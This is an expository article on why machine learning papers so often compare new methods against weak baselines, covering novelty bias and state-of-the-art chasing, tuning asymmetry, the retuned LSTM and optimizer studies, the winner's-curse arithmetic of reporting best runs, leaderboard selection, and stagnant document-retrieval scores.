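# Novelty Bias and State-of-the-Art Chasing as Causes of Neglected Baselines

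## What a baseline is and what an author gains from a weak one

In machine learning, a baseline is the simpler, older or standard method against which researchers compare a new one. Researchers judge much of the field's progress by such comparisons. A baseline is weak when researchers choose, tune or measure it badly, so that it scores lower than it could and the new method looks better by comparison. Critics often attribute weak baselines to how the field rewards research, and they blame two habits in particular. Novelty bias is the tendency to reward a new method over an equally good or better result from a known one. State-of-the-art (SOTA) chasing is research aimed at beating the best reported score, whether or not anyone learns anything from it.

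In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) repeated the statistician Bradley Efron's remark that new methods always look better than older ones. The problem remains twenty years later. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on graph learning, which deals with data in the form of networks. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly below a result that another paper had already recorded for it. That figure is probably too high, because a single low entry in a large table is enough to count a paper, and the extraction can mix results from different test conditions. It is still too large to blame on a few careless authors. The count shows that baselines were weak, but it doesn't establish the cause.

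### How an empirical paper makes its case

An empirical paper usually proposes a method and supports it with a table of scores. Suppose a researcher has a new way to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. She takes a public collection of reviews that people have already labelled, trains her program on most of them, and counts how many of the rest it sorts correctly. The fixed collection and the scoring rule together make a benchmark. She then runs the same test on a baseline, in this case an older neural network, and reports both scores.

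| Method | Reviews sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Older network (baseline) | 77.0% |
| New method | 80.0% |

She wants the reader to conclude that her idea raises the score by three points. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers, describes this as the field's usual reasoning, in which a better score than the relevant baselines counts as a contribution and the benchmark stands in for similar real-world problems. If 80 also exceeds every published score on the benchmark, the new method becomes the state of the art.

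A baseline serves the same purpose as the placebo group in a drug trial. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes it as an experimental control, which is only useful if the baseline and the new method differ in the new idea and little else. In an ablation, the researcher removes one component of the method and measures how much the score drops. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, argue that a new deep learning method needs ablations, a comparison with a simpler class of model, and a comparison with the best existing models of similar complexity. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, ablations may show that every part of an elaborate system helps, even though a much simpler model does just as well.

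Before training, the researcher must also choose settings that the program does not learn for itself, such as the learning rate, which governs how large a correction it makes after each error. Searching for good values is called hyperparameter tuning. These settings and small details of implementation can matter more than the paper's main idea. Liao and colleagues give the example of PPO, an algorithm for training programs by trial and reward. PPO came with refinements such as better initialisation and scaling of the rewards, and adding these improved results more than switching to PPO from its predecessor, TRPO.

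### Three ways a baseline becomes weak

The researcher can choose the wrong method for comparison. If she had compared hers only with a word-counting program from the 1990s that scores 71, she would have reported a nine-point lead and left out the older network. Boulesteix (2015), in *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research*, warns against comparisons with methods that nobody uses any more, but concedes that recent methods do not always come with usable software. Unless a task has a clear best method, authors choose which methods to compare against. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists this freedom as a pitfall, along with the freedom to choose benchmarks.

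Feature selection, which means deciding which columns of a dataset to keep, has no standard baselines. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) reports that new methods almost always beat every baseline in the papers that introduce them, but perform well less consistently when independent authors test them. The win rate also falls as the number of baselines or datasets rises. Some of that fall may occur simply because ten rivals are harder to beat than two, so the contrast with independent tests is better evidence that authors choose their comparisons selectively.

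She can also choose the right baseline but tune it poorly. Suppose she runs the older network at its default learning rate but tunes her own method over fifty trial runs. The older network scores 77, when a proper search would have given 79.5. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, calls a baseline "weak" when it did not go through the same selection procedure as the new model.

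Optimizers, the procedures that adjust a language model's internal numbers during training, are a real example. The standard one is AdamW, and developers of alternatives have claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately on models of up to about half a billion parameters, in six combinations of model size and amount of training data. They extrapolated from the results to choose settings for models of 1.2 billion parameters. They found that many earlier papers had run AdamW with a recipe borrowed from GPT-3, and that changing only the learning rate in that recipe could double the training speed of a model with 100 million parameters. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were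 only about 1.1 times as fast. The better alternatives did have a real advantage, but weak baselines had made it look much larger.

Convention partly determines how much tuning is enough. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should cover and asks for comparable tuning budgets for the baseline and the new optimizer. It adds that a comparison can also be biased against the new optimizer, which may look worse than it is if forced to use AdamW's settings.

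Finally, she can measure the baseline unfairly. Suppose she copies the 77 from an earlier paper, where the test included lukewarm three-star reviews, which are hard to classify. She leaves those out of her own test. Both numbers are correct, but comparing them doesn't show whether her method is better. Differences of this sort can easily change a score by more than the gains that papers report. In machine translation, Liao and colleagues report, undisclosed choices such as whether to lower-case the text can move the usual score, BLEU, by as much as 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one leaderboard were 0.14 apart. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026) recommends that authors test every method on the same items, mark copied numbers, and copy only where the data split, the input features and the tuning all match.

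Statistical tests offer little protection against a weak baseline. If the researcher runs her badly tuned network ten times, she may score within a tenth of a point of 77.0 every time, and the difference from 80 will be highly significant. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, point out that such tests measure the variation within one set-up and don't show whether the set-up was good.

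### The author's private calculation

In the poorly tuned version of the example, the new method's true score is 80 and the older network would score 79.5 if properly tuned, so the real lead is half a point. The table shows a lead of three points, and five-sixths of that comes from neglect of the baseline.

Suppose the researcher has one free week before the deadline. If she spends it tuning the baseline, the baseline's score can't fall, because she can always go back to the setting she had. Every point it gains comes off her lead, and full success would cut that lead from 3.0 points to 0.5. If she spends the week on her own method instead, its score can't fall either, and every point it gains adds to her lead. If it reaches 80.4, for example, her lead grows to 3.4. Either choice takes the same effort, but the lead, which reviewers will use to judge the paper, ends up 2.9 points larger if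 she works on her own method.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper with a three-point lead has a 50% chance of acceptance and a paper with a half-point lead has a 20% chance. If a thorough week on the baseline shrinks an author's lead from three points to half a point, it lowers her chance of acceptance by 30 percentage points. The obvious deterrent to skipping that week is exposure. But if there is a one in twenty chance that her paper appears and somebody later reruns the baseline properly, the embarrassment would have to be as bad for her as losing six publications to make the week worthwhile. Her incentives change if reviewers demand strong baselines or if she has to rely on the result herself. A company about to install the system loses money on a false gain, and Rendle and colleagues remark that people who run real systems often do have reason to improve the method they already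 have.

An honest researcher can end up with a weak baseline. Suppose her new method scored 76 on its first run. She assumed that something was broken, found a bug, and kept adjusting the method until it reached 80. The baseline scored 77, which looked about right, so she moved on. She could defend each decision, but she did more to improve her own method than the baseline. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, write that authors will probably look for a bug when their own method does badly but accept a bad result from a competing one. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, add that honest researchers tend to resolve ambiguous choices in favor of the result they hope for, and that publication pressure encourages this.

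Two studies offer some evidence of this imbalance. In *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021), a benchmark for classifying images with little training data, careful tuning raised the baseline well above its published results. It helped the proposed methods far less, so their inventors had evidently tuned them well already. Buchka and colleagues surveyed comparisons of methods for cleaning up one kind of genetic data. The newer method ranked above the older one in 94.7% of comparisons (18 of 19) in the papers that introduced it, but in only 64.3% of later comparisons by authors with no stake in either. The survey was small, and they call it illustrative. The 64.3% figure also suggests that the newer methods were better on average, but by less than their inventors reported.

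Authors' own accounts are more favourable. Varoquaux's *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* reports that most respondents at these two leading conferences had tuned their baselines, typically about four of them. Fewer than half of those asked replied, and the tuning they reported was light. A typical search covered three to five settings with fewer than 50 training runs, but trying every combination of three values for four settings takes 81. An author who truthfully reports tuning a baseline may therefore still have left it well short of its best performance.

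### Reward for novelty and reward for records

The calculation so far treats acceptance as a single prize, but the field rewards both new ideas and high scores. Suppose a second researcher spends a month tuning the older network's settings and reaches 80.3, a new record. She would win a contest, but a reviewer who wants a new idea would find none. An ingenious new design that scores 79 would satisfy that reviewer but lose the contest.

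Studies of what researchers say they value treat novelty and performance separately. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) lists them as two of ten values, drawn from a hand reading of 100 abstracts. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) analyses highly cited machine learning papers and finds that most tend to stress the novelty of their method or theoretical result. Stated values are weak evidence of how reviewers decide. Rendle and colleagues, writing from experience of film recommendation, say that novelty is a key criterion, that good results with a known method earn little, and that researchers therefore put little effort into getting them.

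The researcher faces a dilemma because her paper has to be new and also has to win. The older method is then included only to be beaten, and nobody involved gains if it does well. Neither the reward for a new idea nor the reward for a high score would create this dilemma alone. If only the score counted, she would have every reason to tune the older network, since it might win, whereas a paper judged only on its idea could report a half-point lead, or none, without losing anything.

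### Other explanations

An author's gain from a weak baseline does not prove that the gain is why the baseline is weak. At least four other things could weaken a baseline, and where they do, changing the reward alone would do little to strengthen it.

Lack of expertise is perhaps the most serious alternative explanation for weak baselines. Inventors know their own method better than anyone else's, so Hand expected substantial bias in favour of new methods. Rendle and colleagues mention "knobs", such as recentring the data or stopping training early, that experienced users adjust without thinking and outsiders do not know exist. Nießl and colleagues re-evaluated four biostatistics methods, each on the study design that another method's inventors had used, and three of them did worse. The change of datasets accounted for most of the decline, but the team could not rule out that their own inexperience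 with the methods contributed. If lack of expertise is the main cause, a baseline should improve when its inventor runs it, even if nobody's rewards change.

Varoquaux attributes the light tuning in the survey to lack of compute. That explains why authors do little tuning overall, but it explains less well how they divide it, since someone limited to 50 runs still decides which method gets them. It also fits some fields better than others. Ellington and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write baselines for 36 prediction tasks from leading science journals, each a single script that could run for at most half an hour on ordinary processors. On 12 of the tasks, the typical attempt matched or beat the published deep learning method. The model had access to the published score for most tasks, which may have helped it, and the researchers did not examine which baselines the original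 papers had included. For tasks like these, though, lack of compute is a poor reason to leave out a strong baseline.

If haste causes understated baselines, a few minutes' search should be enough to correct the numbers. Ritzert found fewer understated baselines on a family of datasets with a public, manually maintained leaderboard, where the best known score is easy to look up. This fits haste, but it fits the incentive account about as well, because a leaderboard also makes it easy for a reviewer to catch a number that is too low.

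Honest error, the last of the four, should hurt the new method as often as its competitors. Nießl and colleagues found that the code behind one of their four papers miscalculated the accuracy measure in a way that favoured the competitors, and correcting it increased the new method's lead. Such cases would be common if all the mistakes in a field were innocent and equally likely to survive checking. If nearly all the surviving mistakes favour the new method, something is filtering them, whether the author's selective search for bugs or the selection of large gains for publication.

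Weak baselines also turn up where no career is at stake. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined papers written by AI agents and found that many compared their method mainly with older or easier baselines and missed the closest recent work. The agents learned what a paper looks like from papers that people wrote, so they may have picked up the habit there.

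## Two essays of 2018 that blamed the field's rewards

In two short essays of 2018, researchers argued that machine learning's rewards weaken its baselines. Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018), in *Winner's Curse?*, presented at a workshop of the ICLR conference, wrote that results were arriving faster than the field's experimental rigour was improving. That July, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, described four bad habits of machine learning papers, including a failure to find out where an improvement came from. By the end of the year NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, was hosting the workshop *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning* (2018), whose organisers wanted a record of practices that researchers should stop accepting.

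Both essays are position papers whose writers chose examples to support an argument and did not survey the field. The essays are therefore better evidence of how working researchers explained weak baselines than of how common they were. The essays are also not independent, because Lipton and Steinhardt cite the earlier one and draw on some of the same studies.

### The culture of wins

Sculley and colleagues complain that researchers had come to run experiments to get a "win", meaning a higher number than anyone else's, rather than to understand why a method works. A researcher who only wants a win can stop once she has one, without finding out which of her changes produced the gain or whether the older method would have improved as much with the same care.

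They trace this culture to the conditions in which researchers work. One is the fear of being scooped. In the earlier example, spending a week tuning the baseline shrank the researcher's lead, and in a crowded field it would also give a competitor time to publish first. Skilled reviewers are scarce, so fewer papers reach someone who would notice an undertuned baseline. Many groups also test ideas on the same benchmarks at once, so some will win by luck.

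The remaining condition, that acceptance rates stayed constant while submissions grew, is only loosely true of the conference where they presented the essay. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 Statistics*, ICLR accepted 198 of 490 submissions in 2017 (40%) and 337 of 1,013 in 2018 (33%). A constant rate would not make competition harsher, since each paper's chances would stay the same. The trouble comes from the number of submissions, because ICLR needed about twice as much reviewing in 2018 as in 2017. This cause is therefore largely the same as the shortage of reviewers, except where the acceptance rate also falls.

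Most of the remedies would mean more work for authors. Sculley and colleagues want them to tune the important settings of every method, including baselines, and publish the tuning results. They also want authors to run ablations and report at least one negative result, a case in which the new method does no better than the old one. Requiring a negative result is the most unusual of these demands. It would give authors less reason to hide failures, though they could still choose a harmless one to report. All of this takes time, and the essay had just explained why authors feel they have none. An author who adopts the remedies alone risks being scooped by one who does not, so they can only work if reviewers demand them of everybody.

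### The retuned LSTM

Sculley and colleagues gather five recent studies in which careful experiments had undercut earlier claims. The best-known result, on language models, comes from *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), but Sculley and colleagues mistakenly credit it to a reinforcement learning study by Henderson and colleagues. Lipton and Steinhardt also use the result and attribute it correctly. Language modelling has since moved on to a different design, the transformer, but the result still shows clearly how a neglected baseline can affect a field's rankings.

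The baseline was the LSTM, a network design from 1997 that reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal memory as it goes. Melis and colleagues compared it with two newer designs: the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN), which had set records on several datasets, and NAS, which an automated search had found among thousands of candidates. The main test was to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. Models were scored by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were picking from 60 equally likely words.

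Melis and colleagues gave each design the same number of adjustable parameters and used the same automatic tuner for every design. The table compares their results at 24 million parameters with the best scores from earlier papers for models with 24 to 28 million.

| Design | Earlier published perplexity | After equal tuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (baseline) | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
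| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Even with only 10 million parameters, it reached 59.6, beating the 62.4 that a NAS model with 54 million had scored in its original paper. The LSTM improved more than the other models, as one would expect if inventors had already tuned their own designs but not the LSTM.

These results don't establish that the LSTM is the best of the three, because Melis and colleagues tried it at three depths and each of the others at only one, which gave it more chances to do well. With a single layer it scored 59.5, level with NAS. They estimated that scores varied randomly by about 0.4 points between runs, and treated a gap of 1.0 as reliable. On a second collection of text, WikiText-2, the LSTM had a clear lead. On a third, where the task was to predict characters, the designs were much closer, and none matched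 the best published score, probably because Melis and colleagues trained for about a tenth as long. They concluded that the designs were closely matched, which was still damaging for papers that had presented the newer ones as advances.

The LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned in 2017 did not stay a strong baseline for long. NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a public list of results, includes a modified LSTM that Melis published in 2022. Both models have 24 million parameters, but the newer one scores 38.0 on WikiText-2, against 65.9 for the best of the 2017 models. Part of that gain comes from letting the newer model keep adapting while it reads the test text.

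Melis and colleagues think the LSTM was a weak baseline because the RHN's inventors had probably tuned their own model more extensively than anyone had tuned the LSTM. They call this "nearly unavoidable during model development" and do not blame rewards. The honest researcher in the earlier example did the same when she kept adjusting her own method until it worked. Tuning the models equally also took a lot of compute. The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs, and trying every combination of five values for each of six settings would have taken 15,625. The result that both essays rely on is therefore strong evidence that the baseline was weak, but habit and lack of compute explain that weakness about as well as incentives do.

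### Weaker exhibits

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017), the study that Sculley and colleagues credited by mistake, examined algorithms that learn by trial and reward, mostly on simulated robots. Henderson's team ran one standard baseline, TRPO, from three public codebases with the same settings. On a task in which a two-legged figure learns to run, its average reward was 1,939 with one codebase, 834 with another and 205 with the third. An author can therefore report a poor score for TRPO, deliberately or by accident, by using a codebase that gives low rewards.

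Henderson and colleagues also trained TRPO ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), although both groups ran the same algorithm. Papers at the time often reported averages over five runs or fewer.

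Differences between codebases persist. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compares five implementations of PPO, TRPO's successor, on 56 video games. After the researchers corrected one inconsistency in how long the games lasted, the better implementations still differed significantly on nine games. On the game Atlantis, average scores in three of the codebases ranged from about 881,000 to 2.09 million. Such differences can favour either side of a comparison, so they produce a bias only if researchers let the results influence which code they choose or when they stop looking for faults in it.

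Another example comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tried 100 combinations of settings for each of seven GANs on four image datasets. Most of the GANs could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and a poor method could beat a good one if it was tuned much more. The researchers found no evidence that any variant consistently outperformed an early version called the non-saturating GAN.

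The word "consistently" matters here. In the study's table of best scores, a later variant called WGAN has a better average than the non-saturating GAN on all four collections, though on the handwritten digits the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. On photographs of faces, a refinement of WGAN scored 30 and the non-saturating GAN 55, where lower is better. The study shows that authors had claimed more than they could support, but not that several years of new methods had achieved nothing.

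Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, tested ways for a neural network to estimate its own uncertainty. They used the estimates to make a series of choices, each of which brings a reward and some information. Many methods that had done well at ordinary prediction did badly. A simple method, which fits a linear model to the output of the network's last hidden layer, was robust and easy to tune. The results show the danger of narrow testing more than of weak baselines, because earlier researchers had rarely tested their methods on decisions.

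### Gains from an unknown source

The second of Lipton and Steinhardt's four trends is the one that matters for baselines. Researchers change several things at once, report that the combination works, and never find out which change was responsible. Readers then assume that every change was necessary, and the researchers appear to have done more work than they did. The other three trends concern how researchers write, which includes presenting speculation as explanation, adding mathematics to impress, and choosing misleading terms.

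This fault is often the same thing as a weak baseline. Suppose the researcher's new method for sorting reviews is the older network plus a new layer, cleaner data and a better learning rate. It scores 80, against 77 for the older network as first trained. If she had removed only the new layer, the score would have fallen to just 79.8. That ablation would have given her a strong baseline, the older network trained properly, and shown her that the new layer added only 0.2 points.

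Lipton and Steinhardt give an example from reading comprehension, where programs answer questions about news stories. Researchers who examined one such task found that a program could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence, and that only 2% clearly needed several. Simpler neural networks and even linear classifiers outperformed the elaborate designs that earlier papers had tested on the task. Lipton and Steinhardt also write that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it can be impractical.

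They first blame reviewers, who they say strongly favour technical novelty. Many real improvements come from tuning, data preparation or applying a known method to a new task, and none of these looks like a new idea. An author therefore has reason to present a complicated model without measuring how much the model itself contributes. The essay's section on causes, which is labelled as speculation, adds several other explanations. The field had grown rapidly since about 2012, leaving fewer experienced reviewers for each paper, and inexperienced reviewers may be more likely to demand new architectures. Reviewers may also accept a flawed paper with strong results because the authors might otherwise submit it elsewhere without fixing it. Journalists and investors also offer rewards.

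Some of these causes are more plausible than others. The growth of the field since 2012 cannot have started the problem, because Hand described it in 2006, and Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 2009 study by Armstrong and colleagues that found repeated comparisons with the same weak baselines in document retrieval. Growth may have made matters worse. The evidence about investors comes from Lipton's dealings with them and mainly concerns exaggerated language. Lipton and Steinhardt admit they cannot tell whether lapses in scholarship attracted investors or investors encouraged the lapses. The claim about novelty is more specific and easier to test, but they offer no data for it.

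Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask themselves, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" This question would help the author in the earlier example, who lowered her chance of acceptance by tuning the baseline.

Lipton and Steinhardt also give arguments against their own advice. A field that publishes quickly and carelessly may learn faster overall than one that checks everything. Their example is a 2012 paper that helped start the deep learning boom with its results on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. The paper introduced several techniques without ablations, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. But the results were so significant, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it. High standards could also delay unusual ideas, as they do in economics, where a paper can take years to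 publish. And some researchers could specialise in inventing methods while others check them.

They reply that their standards usually take only a few extra days of experiments, and that authors should set them aside if an idea cannot be shared otherwise. That estimate may be fair for an ablation, but it is far too low for the retuning studies that both essays praise. Lucic and colleagues used nearly seven years of processor time. The ImageNet example is also less of an exception than it looks. Melis and colleagues point out that when neural networks first displaced older language models, the gains were large enough to show despite careless tuning. By 2017 researchers were comparing one deep network with another, and the differences were so much smaller that a badly tuned baseline could easily account for them.

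### The arithmetic of the winner's curse

Even well-tuned baselines do not protect a field from lucky results. The winner's curse takes its name from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's worth. Similarly, when researchers select a score because it is the highest, it tends to overstate how good the method is. Sculley and colleagues mention multiple testing but do not work through the calculation, which is short.

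Suppose a researcher trains the same program 20 times with different random seeds, and the scores follow a bell curve around their true average. If one run has probability *p* of scoring below a given value, all 20 runs do so with probability *p* to the power of 20. This equals one half when *p* is 0.966, which corresponds to a score 1.82 standard deviations above the average. The best of 20 runs therefore has an even chance of being more than 1.82 standard deviations too high. Its average excess is slightly larger, at 1.87 standard deviations, because the best score is occasionally much higher. In general, the expected excess for the best of *n* runs, in standard deviations, is the integral of *n* · *x* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) over all *x*, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *x* and Φ is the share of it below *x*.

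| Runs from which the author reports the best | Expected excess over the true average (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

A baseline is at a disadvantage when it gets fewer runs than the new method. Suppose the two are equally good, each with a true score of 79.5 and a standard deviation of half a point. If the researcher reports the best of 20 runs for the new method and a single run for the baseline, she can expect a lead of about 0.9 points by chance. If she reports the best of 20 for both, both scores are too high, but the expected lead is zero. Henderson and colleagues wrote that it was not uncommon for authors to report only their best few runs, and Lucic and colleagues wrote that GAN researchers often reported only their best score.

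The figure of 1.87 is the worst case for 20 runs, because it assumes that they differ only by luck. When a tuner compares good settings with bad ones, most of the runs have no chance of producing the best score. Melis and colleagues measured the effect by retraining their best models with new seeds. On the data used for tuning, the selected models had scored about one standard deviation better than the reruns, or a few tenths of a point of perplexity. Proper tuning had improved the LSTM by more than ten points, so in that case, at least, neglecting the baseline distorted the results far more than luck did.

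The same arithmetic applies across a whole field. Suppose 20 groups each test a worthless idea against a perfectly tuned baseline, and each counts a result as a win if luck alone would produce one that good only 5% of the time. Each group has a 95% chance of correctly finding no gain. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find none is 0.95^20, or 36%. So there is a 64% chance that at least one group gets a win, and on average one does. If that group publishes and the others move on, readers see only the success, which is publication bias. Every group ran one honest test, so no reviewer could find a fault in the paper. Only repeating the experiment is likely to expose the error, since a worthless idea has only a 5% chance of winning again.

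Weak baselines make this much worse. If the baseline is so badly tuned that a worthless idea beats it half the time, the same 20 groups will average ten wins, and repeating the experiment with the same baseline will not reliably show that those wins are false.

### Luck on present-day leaderboards

Companies now select their best results on a large scale. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's operators had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. A competitor that enters one model once has the same disadvantage as a baseline that is run only once. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had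 its own models on the site, but they supported their complaint with records of two million votes and their own trial.

The simple calculation exaggerates the advantage because versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. Outsiders cannot tell which figure is right because companies do not publish the losing versions.

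They also examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on a different site, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three of the gaps were statistically significant, even before allowing for selection. This matters because a model claimed as state of the art has often moved up by only one place. It doesn't mean that the whole order is noise, since neighbours in a ranking are naturally close.

There is good evidence that repeated testing has done less harm than this arithmetic suggests. Seven years after the first essay, its lead author, Sculley, returned to the subject with Cukierski and colleagues in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). They write that they were "deeply surprised" by studies of what happens when thousands of researchers reuse one test set. Models ranked in nearly the same order on newly collected ImageNet test images as on the old ones.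 In competitions run by the company Kaggle, public rankings also predicted results on hidden data well.

These findings are evidence against the idea that famous rankings are mostly luck. They don't show that the baselines were well tuned, though, because a badly tuned model will also score badly on new images. The 2025 paper favours competitions, in which many teams work on the same task at once, and studies that pool results across them. Its authors did the work at Kaggle, so they have an interest in the answer. Still, a competition addresses the imbalance that Melis and colleagues described, because each team wants its own entry to do well.

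### Claims that later cases can test

Neither essay measured the effect of any reward, but their causal claims lead to different predictions about where weak baselines should appear and what should happen when someone corrects them.

1. Reviewers' taste for novelty leaves known methods undertuned. If so, an old method should improve quickly wherever people can earn money or standing by improving it, and stay neglected where only new methods lead to publication.
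2. Haste weakens baselines. Crowded, fast-moving fields should then have more weak comparisons than slow ones, and the problem should get worse during a boom.
3. Inexperienced or overworked reviewers let weak baselines through. In that case, clear instructions to reviewers, which several conferences have written since 2018, ought to make a visible difference.
4. Parallel testing produces false gains without any neglect. A gain of this kind should shrink when somebody repeats the experiment, while the baseline's score stays where it was. If the gain disappears because the baseline's score rises, the cause was neglect.
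5. Press coverage and investment encourage weak comparisons. Fields with commercial prospects should then be worse than fields without them.
6. Researchers tune their own method simply because they are building it, as Melis and colleagues suggest. Weak baselines should then be about equally common whatever the field rewards, and should become rarer only when someone has the specific job of tuning the old method.

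## Document retrieval: gains that did not add up

Document retrieval has a long record of scores on unchanged tests, which makes it a good place to look for the effects described in the 2018 essays. In ad hoc retrieval, a system ranks a fixed collection of documents by how well they answer a new query. An evaluation campaign called TREC supplies the documents, the queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant. Teams submit their rankings and TREC publishes the scores, so later researchers can compare new methods with the original results.

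The usual score is average precision. For each relevant document, one calculates what share of the results up to and including it are relevant, counting zero if the system missed it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If a query has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. Papers report the mean over all queries.

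### Ten years of reported improvements

Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, collected the scores on TREC collections reported in 106 papers from two leading conferences, SIGIR (1998 to 2008) and CIKM (2004 to 2008). A workshop version from the same year, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, counts 108 papers, four of them by members of the team.

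Dozens of these papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, yet the scores did not rise over the decade. Most fell in the upper half of the original TREC entrants' range, but even in 2008 many new results were below the median entry from ten years earlier. Only three papers had beaten the best automatic entry on any ad hoc collection. The baselines did not rise either, and a paper's final score depended more on how good its baseline was than on the paper's publication date. On the TREC 7 collection, the free search system Terrier scored 0.248, which was better than all but four of the results published since Terrier's release in 2005.

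Armstrong and colleagues concede that the best of many TREC entries owes its score partly to luck, so failing to beat it is less damning than falling below the median. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) makes a more serious criticism. TREC writes each query as a short title, a longer description and a full narrative. The top entries commonly used all three, whereas many papers used only the title, which gives a system less to work with. When Kharazmi's team replotted the title-only results, at least two on every collection beat the best title-only TREC score, and on two collections most of them did. The charge of weak baselines still holds after this correction, but the claim that nothing improved needs qualifying.

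TREC entrants did not clearly improve either. Their raw scores are hard to compare across years because some years' queries are harder than others. In a companion study, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues therefore ran five public search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine collections from 1994 to 2005 as a fixed baseline. Neither the median entries nor the top ones had improved relative to it.

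Published scores stagnated on the other tasks but kept rising on a 2003 TREC web task in which systems look for the key pages on a broad topic. These papers came from the same two conferences, with the same reviewers and the same pressure to publish, so reviewing and publication pressure cannot fully explain the stagnation elsewhere. Perhaps easy gains were still available on this task because it was newer.

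### How every paper can win

Suppose four papers test their ideas on one collection, where the best original entry scored 0.33. The scores are invented.

| Year | Paper's baseline | With the new technique | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 2002 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 2005 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 2008 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Every gain could be real and statistically significant. If someone added all four to the first baseline, the result would be 0.36, a clear record. But nobody built that system. Each paper started from a baseline of about 0.24 and improved on it by the same small amount, so after nine years the best of the four scores is still 0.05 below the old entry.

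Combining the four techniques might not have produced 0.36 anyway. Suppose a basic system fails on 50 of 100 queries. Techniques A and B each fix 10 of the failures, but 8 of those are the same queries, perhaps because both techniques find documents that use synonyms of the query's words. Together they fix 12 failures instead of 20. Testing B on the basic system shows a gain of 10, but testing it on a system that already includes A shows a gain of 2. Researchers call gains additive when they persist after techniques are combined.

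### Neural rankers against a tuned old method

By 2018, neural networks had become the fashionable way to rank documents. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin (2018) applied the complaint in *Winner's Curse?* to his own field and asked whether these networks were any better than the methods they were replacing. He considered only systems trained without search companies' click records.

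Lin's main baseline combined two old methods, BM25 and RM3. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, with more weight for rare words and a correction for length. RM3 takes the top documents from a first search, adds some of their words to the query, and searches again. Lin tuned both by trying every combination of settings on a grid, 760 for BM25 and 27,500 for RM3. He then compared their results on Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles, with those of two recent neural papers, which he did not name.

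The best model in one of the papers scored 0.2971, against 0.2865 for the strongest older method in its table. Lin's tuned combination scored 0.2954 or 0.2973, depending on how he tuned it. This removed most of the lead, although the neural model still put slightly more relevant documents in its top 20. The paper's researchers had built RM3 on a different word-matching formula, which they had tuned as well as Lin could but which was slightly worse than BM25. The other paper's best model scored 0.272 against baselines of 0.238 and 0.250 that the paper called very strong, while Lin's combination scored 0.296 to 0.299. Robust04 was a side experiment for that paper, whose main tests used another collection.

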